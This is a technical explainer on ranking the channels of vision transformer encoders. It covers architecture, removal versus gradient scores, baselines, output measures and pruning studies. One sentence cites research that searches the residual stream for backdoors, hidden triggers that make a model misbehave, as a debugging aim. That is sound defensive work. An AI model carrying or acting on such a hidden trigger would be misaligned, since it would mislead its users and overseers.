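# Ranking feature channels in vision transformer encoders: ablation compared with gradient methods

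## Channels of a vision transformer encoder and what it means to rank them

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector of numbers, and processes the vectors together using the transformer architecture, which was first built for text. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, and many current image encoders still follow it closely. The encoder is the part of the network that produces the vectors, called tokens. A readout, usually much smaller, turns the tokens into an output such as a class label or a robot's next movement.

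All tokens in an encoder have the same length, often 768 numbers, and each of those 768 positions is a channel. Channel 212 is the same channel in every token, but its value differs from token to token. (Image-processing texts also use "channel" for the red, green and blue planes of a photograph, which is a separate meaning.) Ranking channels means ordering them by how strongly the output depends on each one. The ranking depends on where in the encoder the channels are measured, which readout is used, and whether the ranking is for one image or thousands.

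### From pixels to output

ViT-B/16, the "Base" model with patches 16 pixels wide, is the usual reference point. It divides an image of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers, which one learned matrix maps to the 768 channels of a token. The two counts match by coincidence, since the "Large" model maps the same 768 values to 1,024 channels.

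The encoder then puts one extra token in front, called [CLS], which starts as the same learned vector for every image and serves to collect information about the whole picture. It also adds a learned position vector to every token, to preserve information about where each patch came from. The result is an array of 197 rows (tokens) and 768 columns (channels), 151,296 numbers in total. Twelve blocks now update this array without changing its shape. If $z$ is the array entering a block, the block computes

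$$z' = z + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')),$$

where LN stands for LayerNorm, a rescaling step.

Attention moves information between tokens. ViT-B/16 has 12 attention heads per block, and each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each a vector of 64 numbers. For each token, the head takes the dot product of its query with every token's key, divides the results by √64, and applies a softmax to turn them into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output for that token is the weighted average of all the value vectors. The block joins the 12 outputs into one vector of 768 numbers, multiplies it by another learned matrix, and adds the product to the token.

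The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 channels to 3,072 hidden units, applies a smooth nonlinear function called GELU to each unit, and maps the result back to 768 numbers, which the block again adds to the token.

Each block adds its output to the token, so the token at any depth is the sum of its starting vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this sum the residual stream. They were writing about language models, but Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, describes images the same way. Each patch has its own stream, and one patch can affect another's stream only through attention.

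A final LayerNorm and then the readout follow the twelfth block. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' classifier takes only the [CLS] token and, once fine-tuned, is a single matrix with one column per class. Murphy's classifier averages the patch tokens instead. In *HIVE-Bench*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a robot policy that takes every patch token and discards [CLS] and any registers, which are extra learned tokens with no position in the image. The readout limits which activations can affect the output. If a classifier takes only [CLS], what the last MLP adds to the 196 patch tokens never reaches the output, so a hidden unit in block 12 can affect the output only through its value at one of the 197 tokens.

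### LayerNorm ties the channels together

LayerNorm deserves its own formula, because it is the reason that no residual channel can be changed in isolation. It comes from Ba, Kiros and Hinton's *Layer Normalization* (2016). For a token $x$ with $D$ channels,

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma} + b_i, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} x_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}(x_j-\mu)^2}.$$

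Each channel has its own learned gain $g_i$ and bias $b_i$. The encoder computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ separately for each token, and all of that token's channels share them. ViT-B/16 computes them 25 times for each token, twice per block and once at the end.

Suppose a token has 767 channels with values of +1 or −1, roughly balanced, and one channel with a value of 50. Its standard deviation $\sigma$ is about 2.06. Setting the large value to zero reduces $\sigma$ to about 1, so the other 767 channels leave LayerNorm about twice as large as before, even though their inputs are unchanged. The resulting change in the output therefore combines the loss of one channel with the amplification of all the others. For a channel of ordinary size, the amplification is tiny.

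### Sizes of current encoders

The basic shape has lasted. Of the 20 encoders that Liang and colleagues compare, 13 have 768 channels per token, and 11 of those also produce 196 patch tokens per view. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ViT-5*, note that the vision parts of SigLIP-2 and Qwen3-VL, two recent models that combine images and text, keep essentially the original design. The largest encoders are much wider, as the figures from Dosovitskiy and colleagues and from *DINOv3* (2025) show. (DINOv2 and DINOv3 are encoders trained without human labels.)

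| Encoder | Blocks | Residual channels | Heads per block | MLP hidden units per block | MLP hidden units in all blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 12 | 768 | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| ViT-Large | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| ViT-Huge | 32 | 1,280 | 16 | 5,120 | 163,840 |
| DINOv2, giant | 40 | 1,536 | 24 | 4,096 | 163,840 |
| DINOv3, 7B | 40 | 4,096 | 32 | 8,192 | 327,680 |

Some parts have changed, and two of the changes affect channels. Wang and colleagues replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. A token's channels still share a divisor, so they remain coupled. Wang and colleagues also use LayerScale, as DINOv3 does. With LayerScale, a block multiplies each channel of its output by a separate learned factor before adding the output to the stream. Where the factor is close to zero, the block hardly affects that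 channel.

### Three places to find a channel

A phrase such as "channel 212 of block 6" is ambiguous because a block has channels at several points. *Dissecting Representation Structure in Vision Transformers* (Nguyen and Cheung, 2026) extracts features at more than a dozen points, including the queries, keys and values, the output of each linear layer in the MLP, and the stream before and after each normalisation. For ranking, these points fall into the three groups that *A Unified Pruning Framework for Vision Transformers* (Yu and Wu, 2021) uses to shrink an encoder.

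ViT-B/16 has 768 residual channels, which all blocks share. To remove one permanently, Yu and Wu must delete it from the patch embedding, the [CLS] vector, the position vectors, every LayerNorm, every matrix that takes the residual stream as input or adds to it, and the classifier. An analyst who doesn't want to shrink the model can instead ablate the channel at a single depth, after which later blocks can write to it again. The two approaches can give different rankings.

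Each block has its own 768 attention channels, split among the heads, which makes 9,216 in the whole encoder. Yu and Wu treat position $j$ of the query, key and value vectors as one channel and remove all three together. This combines two roles, since queries and keys determine which tokens a head draws on, while values determine what information it takes from them. The heads must stay equal in size for the computation to work, so Yu and Wu set a channel to zero while scoring it and leave removal for later.

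**MLP channels** are the hidden units, 3,072 per block and 36,864 in total. They are the simplest to remove because each one corresponds to only one column of the MLP's first matrix and one row of its second.

The case for treating channels as natural units is also strongest for MLP channels, because GELU acts on each of them separately. It is weaker for residual channels. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix connected to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, which gives no reason to expect single coordinates to be special. In trained models they are special nonetheless, which *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes to Adam, a common training algorithm. Residual channels are therefore worth ranking, though whatever the encoder represents may well be spread over many of them.

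### Why people rank channels

The oldest reason to rank channels is compression. Yu and Wu score every channel, delete the lowest-scoring ones from all blocks at once, and retrain the rest, which yields a thinner network of the same form. They need to identify the least important channels correctly, but the order of the most important ones matters little.

Other researchers want to know what a readout relies on. A probe (a small model trained on frozen features) that recovers depth from a ViT's tokens shows only that the information is present. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) removes directions from the 768-dimensional stream to see which ones the depth estimate depends on. For debugging, Karayalçin et al. similarly search the residual stream for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026). An engineer who can locate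 a fault may be able to repair it without retraining the model. For these purposes the top of the ranking matters most, often on a handful of images.

### Scores from removal and scores from derivatives

The ablation score for channel $k$ is the difference $f - f_{-k}$. Here $f$ is the output for an image, such as the classifier's raw score for "dog", and $f_{-k}$ is the output after replacing the channel's value and rerunning everything downstream. The replacement must not depend on the channel's value for the current image, so it can be zero or an average over many images. A positive score means the channel was pushing the output up. The choice of replacement affects the score a good deal, and each channel needs its own rerun.

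Gradient scores use the derivative $\partial f/\partial h_k$, the rate at which the output changes as channel $k$ moves slightly away from its current value $h_k$. One backward pass through the network computes this derivative for every channel. Saliency is the absolute value of the derivative. Gradient times activation multiplies the derivative by $h_k$ and estimates how much the output would change if the channel were set to zero. The two scores can rank channels differently. For example, a channel with derivative 0.5 and value 0.01 ranks above one with derivative 0.1 and value 4 on saliency, but below it on gradient times activation (0.005 versus 0.4).

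Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers have applied these two techniques, removal and derivatives, to input pixels, training examples and the internal parts of models, mostly with little contact between the groups. The use of the same techniques is one reason people confuse ranking channels with mapping images.

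### Which channel, and which part of the image

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "husky". A heat map can show where in the picture the evidence for that label lies, such as in the snow, but not what the encoder computed from it. Another method lists the encoder channels that the decision depended on, such as 212, 40 and 655. This list doesn't locate the evidence in the picture, and the channel numbers mean little until someone checks which images strongly activate those channels. Zhang and colleagues call the heat map feature attribution and the list component attribution. They describe a case where the input scores may not show that a model relies on a sensitive attribute, while the component scores identify neurons that encode a biased pattern.

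Both answers can come from the same array. Let $a_{t,k}$ be the score of channel $k$ at token $t$, which for the residual stream of ViT-B/16 means 197 × 768 entries. Adding up each column gives one score per channel:

$$s_k = \sum_t a_{t,k}.$$

Adding up each row gives one score per token, and the 196 patch scores form a rough image map when laid out on the 14 by 14 grid. Two sets of scores can give identical maps but very different channel rankings, or the reverse.

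With gradient times activation, the first-order estimate for removing a channel from all tokens equals the sum of the estimates for the individual tokens, but with ablation, the effect of removing a channel from all 197 tokens at once may not equal the sum of the effects of 197 separate removals. With either method, a high score at a given grid position does not prove that the pixels at that position were responsible, because after the first attention step the token there also contains information from other patches.

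### One image or a whole dataset

So far, each score $s_k(x)$ has measured channel $k$ on a single image $x$. Ranking channels for the encoder in general requires combining scores from many images, and the rule for combining them is part of the definition of importance. A plain average lets opposite effects cancel. If a channel raises the "dog" score by 2 on half the images and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its average is zero, whereas averaging the absolute values gives 2. Both averages understate a channel that is rarely active but decisive when it is. If its score is 5 on one image in a thousand and zero on the rest, either average is 0.005, and a compression tool that removes low-scoring channels would delete it.

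Yu and Wu's score is a dataset score from the start. They draw 2,000 training images at random and add up, over those images, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's outputs with and without the channel:

$$s_k = \sum_{i=1}^{2000} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_i \,\|\, p_i), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_c q(c)\log\frac{q(c)}{p(c)}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the intact model's probability distribution over the classes $c$ for image $i$, and $p_i$ is the distribution after removal. The divergence is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so changes cannot cancel out. It also combines all classes and ignores the correct label, so a channel responsible for many of the model's mistakes scores as high as one responsible for its successes. That suits someone who wants a smaller copy of the same model. For finding the cause of the mistakes, a signed score for the wrong class, computed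 on the images where the model fails, would be better.

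## Scoring channels by removing them one at a time

A removal score measures how much the output changes when one channel no longer carries information about the current image. To rank every channel at some point in an encoder, an analyst takes these steps:

1. Choose the images, the output to measure, the baseline value and the site, which means the point in the encoder and the tokens where the removal happens.
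2. Run the intact model on each image and store its output and its activations at the site.
3. Replace the value of channel $j$ at the site with the baseline, leaving all other channels as they were.
4. Rerun everything after the site, without retraining anything.
5. Record the change in the output for each image.
6. Restore channel $j$ and repeat steps 3 to 5 for the next channel.
7. Average each channel's changes over the images and sort the channels by the result.

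Each score therefore measures the effect of removing one channel while keeping all the others. If two channels carry the same information, both can score near zero, because the readout can still use the other one. Most of the studies below use zero as the baseline, which can give misleading scores when a channel's normal values are far from zero. The procedure is also slow, because scoring 768 residual channels on 1,000 images requires 768,000 partial runs.

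### Earlier work on single units

Removal and gradient scores both go back to Mozer and Smolensky's 1988 paper *Skeletonization*, published almost three decades before the transformer. It defines the relevance of a unit as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Mozer and Smolensky decided against judging units by the size of their outgoing weights, because large weights can cancel each other out, the units they feed may already be saturated, and a unit that hardly varies could be replaced by a constant. In one of their toy networks, only the first of four inputs was needed to get every answer right. Relevance was 5.36 for that input and close to zero for the other three, although two of those still had sizeable weights. Computing relevance took a full pass through the training set for every unit, so they estimated it with a derivative in most of their experiments.

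In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) used VGG-16, an image classifier with 4,224 feature maps. A feature map is the convolutional counterpart of a channel, with one value at each image position. The researchers fine-tuned the network to recognise 200 bird species, then removed each map in turn and recorded the change in loss. They called the resulting order the "oracle" ranking and used it as the standard for judging criteria that need less computation, since recomputing it at every pruning step would have been too slow.

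In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed units to test whether those that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so the selective units, if anything, mattered less.

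*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) showed that this result depends on the output measure. Removing one unit that responds to beds from a network that classifies 365 kinds of places lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A ranking by overall accuracy would have put this unit near the bottom. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units, when removed individually, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing other units did, but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more, which reconciles the two studies.

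In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ranked the 512 units of VGG-16's last convolutional layer separately for each type of place. For "ski resort", the task was to tell ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. Removing the top four units together cut accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%. When they kept only those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7%. They ranked the units on training images and measured the group removals on held-out images. Any ranking of hundreds of channels should be tested this way, because some of the top channels will have scored high by luck on the images used to rank them.

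### Which tokens and which layers

Studies of convolutional networks usually remove a whole feature map. The equivalent in a vision transformer is to replace the channel's value in every token at once. This gives one score per channel and predicts the effect of deleting that channel. It also prevents later attention layers from using the channel's original values in other tokens.

Removing the channel from one token at a time shows which tokens it matters in, but at a single depth ViT-B/16 then needs 151,296 scores per image instead of 768. Attention can also carry similar information from neighbouring patches, so the scores may all be small even when the channel matters. If the readout takes only [CLS], removing the channel from that token alone is the obvious choice at the end of the encoder, since no other token can affect the output there.

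The choice of layers depends on the purpose. For compression, a residual channel should be removed from every block, because the final deletion affects them all. But this mixes several effects together, which is a problem for someone who wants to know what the encoder computes. Channel 212 might hold position information in block 2 and evidence for "dog" in block 11, and an analyst can learn little about either from a single score for both. Removing the channel at one depth separates these effects and disturbs the encoder less.

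For residual channels, it also matters on which side of LayerNorm the replacement happens. If the analyst sets channel $i$ to zero before LayerNorm, it comes out as

$$b_i - g_i\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma},$$

which is generally not zero, and the other channels shift slightly too. Zeroing after LayerNorm puts an actual zero into the next matrix and leaves the other channels alone. However, it removes the channel only from that one attention layer or MLP, while the residual stream still carries it to later blocks. Physical deletion differs from both, because LayerNorm then computes its mean and standard deviation over 767 channels instead of 768. MLP hidden units avoid the problem. Setting one to zero after GELU has exactly the same effect as deleting it.

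### Keeping or dropping the sign

Molchanov and colleagues distinguish two versions of their oracle. The signed version ranks feature maps by how the loss changes when each is removed, so it favours deleting maps whose removal improves the model. The absolute version ranks them by the size of that change in either direction, so it favours keeping any map whose removal would alter the model's behaviour. Scores based on absolute change gave better accuracy in their pruning experiments.

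The sign of the score is worth keeping for diagnosis. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) describes an experiment on models that answer questions about images using features from several encoder blocks. In one model, zeroing the features from block 12 lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, from 40.6% to 35.5%, while zeroing those from block 3 raised it by 3.7 points. Ranking by absolute change would put block 3 second, far ahead of blocks 6 and 9 at about 0.1 points, and hide that the model answered better without it. These figures are for whole blocks in a model trained once, but removing a channel can also raise accuracy.

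It also matters when the analyst takes the absolute value. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) defines a neuron's ablation score as

$$s_g = \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,L - L_{-g}\,]\,\bigr|,$$

where $L$ is the loss of the intact model on an example and $L_{-g}$ is the loss without neuron $g$. The averaging comes first, so opposite effects on different examples still cancel, despite the absolute value. It is safest to store the signed change for every image in step 5, because the analyst can compute any of these scores from it later.

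### What to measure at the output

The output measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives an image a raw score, or logit, of 5 for "dog" and 3 for "wolf". Removing each of three channels has the following effects:

| Channel removed | Dog logit | Wolf logit | Drop in dog logit | Drop in margin (dog minus wolf) | KL divergence | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
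| None | 5 | 3 | – | – | – | dog |
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | dog |
| B | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.07 | dog |
| C | 5 | 5.2 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.41 | wolf |

Removing channel A changes the dog logit the most, and removing channel C doesn't change it at all. Scoring the channels by the margin reverses this ranking. Channel A raises both logits equally, so removing it leaves the margin unchanged. The probabilities also stay the same, because the softmax that computes them from the logits gives the same output when every logit shifts by the same amount.

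The logit of one class is simple and is adequate for finding what drives that class's score. The margin between two classes is better for explaining a decision, such as why the model predicted "dog" rather than "wolf", but the analyst must choose the rival class. KL divergence suits compression but doesn't show the direction of a change. It grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits, so a few images with large changes can dominate its average.

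Accuracy is the measure most users of a classifier care about and the easiest to explain, but it is coarse. In the table, removing channel B halves the margin without changing the predicted class, so accuracy would not change. Zhou and colleagues had 50 validation images for each ImageNet class, so class accuracy could only move in steps of two percentage points. Unless the image set is large, many channels tie at zero.

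Accuracy and margin can move in opposite directions. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that ablating some neurons in a language model increased the average logit difference in favour of the right answer but reduced accuracy. A suggested but untested explanation is that the ablation helped greatly on some prompts and not at all on others.

For regression heads, which predict a number instead of a class, correlation with the true values is often the appropriate metric. Correlation is computed over a whole set of images, so there is no per-image change to record, and steps 5 and 7 reduce to one number per channel. Correlation also stays the same when all predictions are shifted or rescaled alike. If removing a channel adds 10 years to every predicted age, the mean error changes but the correlation does not.

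An analyst can also do without a readout. Dong, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *ReMem*, zero single MLP units of a vision transformer and measure how far the final [CLS] vector moves relative to its length. They keep the largest value over all images:

$$\sigma_j = \max_i \frac{\lVert F_i^{(-j)} - F_i \rVert}{\lVert F_i \rVert},$$

where $F_i$ is the [CLS] vector for image $i$ and $F_i^{(-j)}$ is the same vector without unit $j$. The maximum catches units that matter on very few images, which an average would miss. In a late block of a ViT-B, visualisations of the ten highest-scoring units showed complete, recognisable objects. The drawback is that one odd image can decide a unit's rank, and the [CLS] vector may move in a direction that a given readout ignores.

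Finally, the measure should isolate what the encoder contributes. *Loop Before You Leap* also compares accuracy on correctly paired images and questions with accuracy when the images are shuffled. In a second model, zeroing the block 12 features lowered accuracy by one point, from 27.1% to 26.1%, but the gap between correct and shuffled images fell from 6.9 points to 0.6. Most of the model's accuracy evidently didn't depend on seeing the right image, so its most useful visual features looked unimportant when judged by accuracy alone.

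### UP-ViTs: removal scores for compression

UP-ViTs, the pruning framework that Yu and Wu published in 2021, applies the procedure to an entire vision transformer, using the KL score described earlier. Their main test case was DeiT-B, a classifier with the same layout as ViT-B/16, 86.6 million parameters and 81.84% accuracy on ImageNet. Scoring all of its 46,848 channels takes nearly 94 million image evaluations. Yu and Wu rank the channels separately within each component and each block, then delete the same proportion everywhere. They never compare scores across blocks, so a block full of useful channels loses as many as a block full of redundant ones.

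Yu and Wu removed half of the channels in one step to produce a network the size of DeiT-S. They then trained the remaining network for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) with distillation, which uses the original model's output probabilities as an additional target. The resulting network had 22.1 million parameters and reached 81.56% accuracy, 0.28 points below the original, while processing images three times as fast. The standard DeiT-S, which has the same shape, reached 79.85%.

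Removing channels all at once also worked better than removing them in stages. When Yu and Wu shrank DeiT-B to the smaller DeiT-T shape, a single cut gave 75.79% accuracy, while a four-stage version that recalculated scores and retrained between cuts gave 74.51%. Recalculating scores might help because each deletion changes the importance of the remaining channels, but this comparison doesn't settle whether it did, since the two versions also used different training schedules.

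### Why accuracy after fine-tuning says little about the ranking

The 81.56% result shows that the whole recipe compresses DeiT-B well. It is weak evidence that the removal scores rank the channels correctly, because 200 epochs of training can repair a lot of the damage from removing the wrong ones. Mozer and Smolensky had already noted how easily their small networks recovered from losing a unit.

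Yu and Wu compare pruning with training from scratch. Without distillation, the pruned DeiT-T reached 76.11% after 200 epochs, while a randomly initialised network of the same shape reached 72.65% after 500. The gap of about 3.5 points shows that starting from DeiT-B's weights helps. However, Yu and Wu don't compare their ranking with a random choice of channels. A random quarter of DeiT-B's channels would also come with trained weights, and these figures don't show how much of the gap it would have closed.

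Another of their experiments suggests that the exact choice of channels may not matter much. They tried three rules for distributing deletions among the attention heads, and each rule left a different set of channels. After 50 epochs of training on a tenth of ImageNet, the three networks scored 48.51%, 48.45% and 48.05%.

Other pruning studies report similar results. *ToaSt* (2026) compares three weight-based criteria for pruning attention layers and finds final accuracies of 76.12% to 76.24% for DeiT-Small and 80.54% to 81.20% for Swin-Small, a related design. In convolutional networks, *Out-of-the-box channel pruned networks* (2020) finds that choosing channels at random is generally as good as choosing them by the sum of their absolute weights, especially when compression is mild. *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2022) reports that newer criteria do no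 better than simple weight norms under equal conditions, and that the length of fine-tuning strongly affects the result.

The choice of what to remove can still matter when there is little retraining. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) removes whole blocks from DINOv2 and then trains only the classifier head for five epochs. On a pest dataset, accuracy was 95.00% after removing blocks chosen by a similarity ranking and 85.83% after removing random blocks. On a plankton dataset with heavier pruning, random removal did better, with 92.63% against 88.64%. The study removes blocks rather than channels, and its ranking doesn't use removal scores, but the reversal shows why every such experiment needs a random control. A more informative test of the ranking itself compares accuracy before any retraining with the accuracy after deleting the same number of random channels.

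### Removal scores in recent transformer research

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 still defines a channel's importance by the exact effect of removing it, but researchers often estimate that effect when there are many channels. *On the creation of narrow AI* prunes neurons by the ablation score given above where that is practical to compute, and otherwise by a gradient estimate of it. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of pruned vision transformers, uses a gradient estimate of mean ablation to pick the 50 most important MLP units for each class. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) selects neurons layer by layer with integrated gradients, which average derivatives along a path of activation values.

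Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, remove hidden units one at a time in ViT-B/32, two other transformers and convolutional networks. They measure the effect on units in the next layer instead of the final output, to trace which units feed which. If removing unit $c$ lowers the activation of a unit in the next layer, they use the size of the drop as the strength of the connection. They count any increase as zero. This rule suits a search for supporting connections, but it would miss the main effect of a unit that mostly suppresses others. A strong connection also doesn't imply that the unit affects the classifier's answer, since later layers may not use the output of the unit it feeds.

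### DReX: 384 channels of a DINOv3 encoder

*DReX* (Skaza, Madinei and colleagues, 2025) applies one-at-a-time removal to a modern encoder. Its model predicts how visually complex people find an image. It combines the 384-channel [CLS] token of a frozen DINOv3 ViT-S/16 with 3,840 features from a frozen ResNet-50, a convolutional network. A small trained module weighs and merges the two sets of features, and an MLP turns the result into a complexity score. On the 2,880 test images of IC9600, a dataset of images rated for complexity by people, the predictions had a Pearson correlation of $r = 0.9581$ with the human ratings.

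Skaza and colleagues set each of the 384 [CLS] channels to zero in turn and measured the change in $r$ over the test images:

$$\Delta r_j = r^{(-j)} - r.$$

A negative value means that the channel was helping. Zeroing a channel at this site takes little compute because the encoder has already finished, and only the small trained part has to run again.

Skaza and colleagues checked each change in $r$ with a paired permutation test, which swaps the intact and ablated predictions on randomly chosen images and recomputes the difference in $r$. Repeating this many times shows how often chance produces a difference as large as the observed one. With 384 tests at a threshold of 0.01, about four channels with no effect would pass by chance, so they applied a false discovery rate correction at 0.01, which keeps the expected share of false positives among the selected channels to 1%. Only a small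 subset of the 384 channels passed.

Zeroing the whole DINOv3 branch lowered $r$ by only 0.0273, to 0.9307, whereas zeroing the ResNet branch lowered it by 0.1192. If the 0.0273 were spread evenly over 384 channels, each would account for about 0.00007. A channel can therefore pass the test with an effect too small to matter in practice, and a channel that fails may still be useful. The ranking also depends on which other features the model uses. A DINOv3 channel that carries the same information as ResNet-50 may score near zero here and high in a model that uses DINOv3 alone. Skaza and colleagues measured the effects on the test images and, unlike Bau and colleagues, did not check the selected channels on a further set.

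Skaza and colleagues also computed gradient times activation for the same 384 channels, averaging its absolute value over the images. A minority of channels dominated these scores too, but they don't report how well the two rankings correlate or how many top channels they share. The rankings could easily differ, since a channel that adds the same amount to every prediction has a large gradient score but no effect on $r$.

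## Choosing the value that replaces a removed channel

A channel's removal score depends on the baseline, which is the value that replaces the channel's own. If a channel equals 50 on every image, replacing it with zero may severely degrade the output, while replacing it with its average, also 50, changes nothing. Both results are correct, because the encoder may depend on the constant even though it carries no information about any particular image. Gradient scores involve the same choice, since gradient times activation assumes a baseline of zero. Methods that hide parts of an image must likewise pick a colour for the hidden pixels.

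### Six baselines

Let $h_{t,k}(x)$ be the value of channel $k$ at token $t$ for image $x$, and let $r$ be its replacement. The averages run over $N$ reference images $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and $T$ tokens.

| Baseline | Replacement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $r = 0$ | What happens if the channel contributes nothing at all? |
| Dataset mean | $r_k = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} h_{t,k}(x_i)$ | How much does the output depend on the channel varying across images and tokens? |
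| Mean per position | $r_{t,k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} h_{t,k}(x_i)$ | How much does it depend on the channel varying across images? |
| Matched noise | $r_{t,k} \sim \mathcal{N}(m_{t,k},\, s_{t,k}^2)$ | Would a random value of typical size do as well? |
| Another image (resample) | $r_{t,k} = h_{t,k}(x')$ | Would the real value from a different image do as well? |
| Optimal constant | $r_k^{*} = \arg\min_r \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(f_{k\leftarrow r}(x),\, f(x)\big)$ | How well could the model do with any fixed value here? |

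For matched noise, $m_{t,k}$ and $s_{t,k}^2$ are the mean and variance of channel $k$ at position $t$ over the reference images. For resampling, $x'$ is an image drawn at random. In the last row, $f_{k\leftarrow r}(x)$ is the output with channel $k$ fixed at $r$, and $L$ measures its distance from the intact output, for instance by KL divergence.

The dataset mean and the per-position mean differ when a channel follows a fixed spatial pattern. For example, if a channel is +3 in the top half of every image and −3 in the bottom half, its dataset mean is zero, and replacing the channel with that mean erases the pattern. The per-position mean reproduces the pattern exactly, so the replacement changes nothing and the channel scores zero. With either mean, the [CLS] token needs its own average. It is one of 197 tokens in ViT-B/16, so a mean over all tokens is almost entirely a mean over patches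 and may be a value the channel rarely takes at [CLS].

The choice of reference images to average over matters as much as the formula. Suppose a channel is 5 on every photograph of a dog and 0 on everything else, and a tenth of the dataset shows dogs. The mean over the whole dataset is 0.5, and replacing the channel's value with 0.5 on a dog photograph removes most of its evidence for "dog". The mean over dog photographs alone is 5, so the replacement changes nothing and the channel appears to have no effect. The narrower average suits a comparison between breeds, but it would hide the channel's role in separating dogs from cats.

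For MLP channels, it also matters whether the value is replaced before or after GELU, though only for some baselines. Zeroing gives the same result either way because GELU maps zero to zero, but using the mean can give different results. For example, suppose a hidden unit's input is −3 on half the images and +3 on the other half. Its mean input is 0, so replacing the input with its mean gives an output of 0. The unit's original outputs are about 0 and 3, so replacing the output with its mean gives about 1.5.

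### How the baselines reorder channels

A linear case shows where the rankings part. Suppose the output changes by $w$ for each unit of change in one channel of [CLS], and the score is the average squared change in the output. If the channel has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ across images, the scores are

$$S_{\text{zero}} = w^2(m^2+s^2), \qquad S_{\text{mean}} = w^2 s^2, \qquad S_{\text{resample}} = 2w^2 s^2.$$

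Replacing a channel with matched noise gives the same score as resampling it. Resampling gives twice the score of mean replacement because both the original value and its replacement vary. The mean is also the optimal constant here because it minimizes the average squared error.

Take two channels with $w = 1$. Channel A has mean 50 and standard deviation 1, and channel B has mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Zero ablation scores A at 2,501 and B at 25, while mean ablation scores A at 1 and B at 25. The two baselines rank the channels in opposite orders because zero ablation adds the $m^2$ term. For channels whose mean is close to zero, the choice between the two baselines hardly matters. In a real encoder the later layers are nonlinear, so the factor of two for resampling is only approximate, and resampling may also reorder channels.

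### LayerNorm spreads the change to other channels

The baseline also determines how much replacing one channel changes the others through LayerNorm. The table shows this for a four-channel token with all gains set to 1 and all biases set to 0.

| First channel | Token before LayerNorm | Token after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Original value | (10, 1, −1, 2) | (1.67, −0.48, −0.96, −0.24) |
| Set to zero | (0, 1, −1, 2) | (−0.45, 0.45, −1.34, 1.34) |
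| Set to a mean of 9.5 | (9.5, 1, −1, 2) | (1.67, −0.47, −0.97, −0.22) |

The original token has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4.18. Zeroing the first channel lowers these to 0.5 and 1.12. Although the other three inputs stay the same, the second channel's normalized value changes sign and the fourth's rises from −0.24 to 1.34. Replacing the first channel's value of 10 with that channel's mean of 9.5 barely changes the token.

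With RMSNorm no signs flip, but zeroing the first channel still makes the other three about 4.2 times as large.

### Replacements that later layers have never met

The zeroed token above may be unlike anything the next layer received in training, in which case there is no reason to expect a sensible response. Researchers call this the off-distribution problem. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, split the damage from a replacement into deletion, where the model loses what the component told it about the input, and spoofing, where the replacement adds false information. The replacement may make one input look like another, or contradict the rest of the activations in a way that never happened in training. An importance score should measure only deletion.

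Using a value from another image reduces the problem, because the channel really takes that value, but the value may not fit the other channels. If the rest of a token indicates a beach and one channel comes from a photograph of a kitchen, the combination may never have occurred. The mean can be unnatural too. A channel that is −4 half the time and +4 the other half has a mean of 0, which it never takes.

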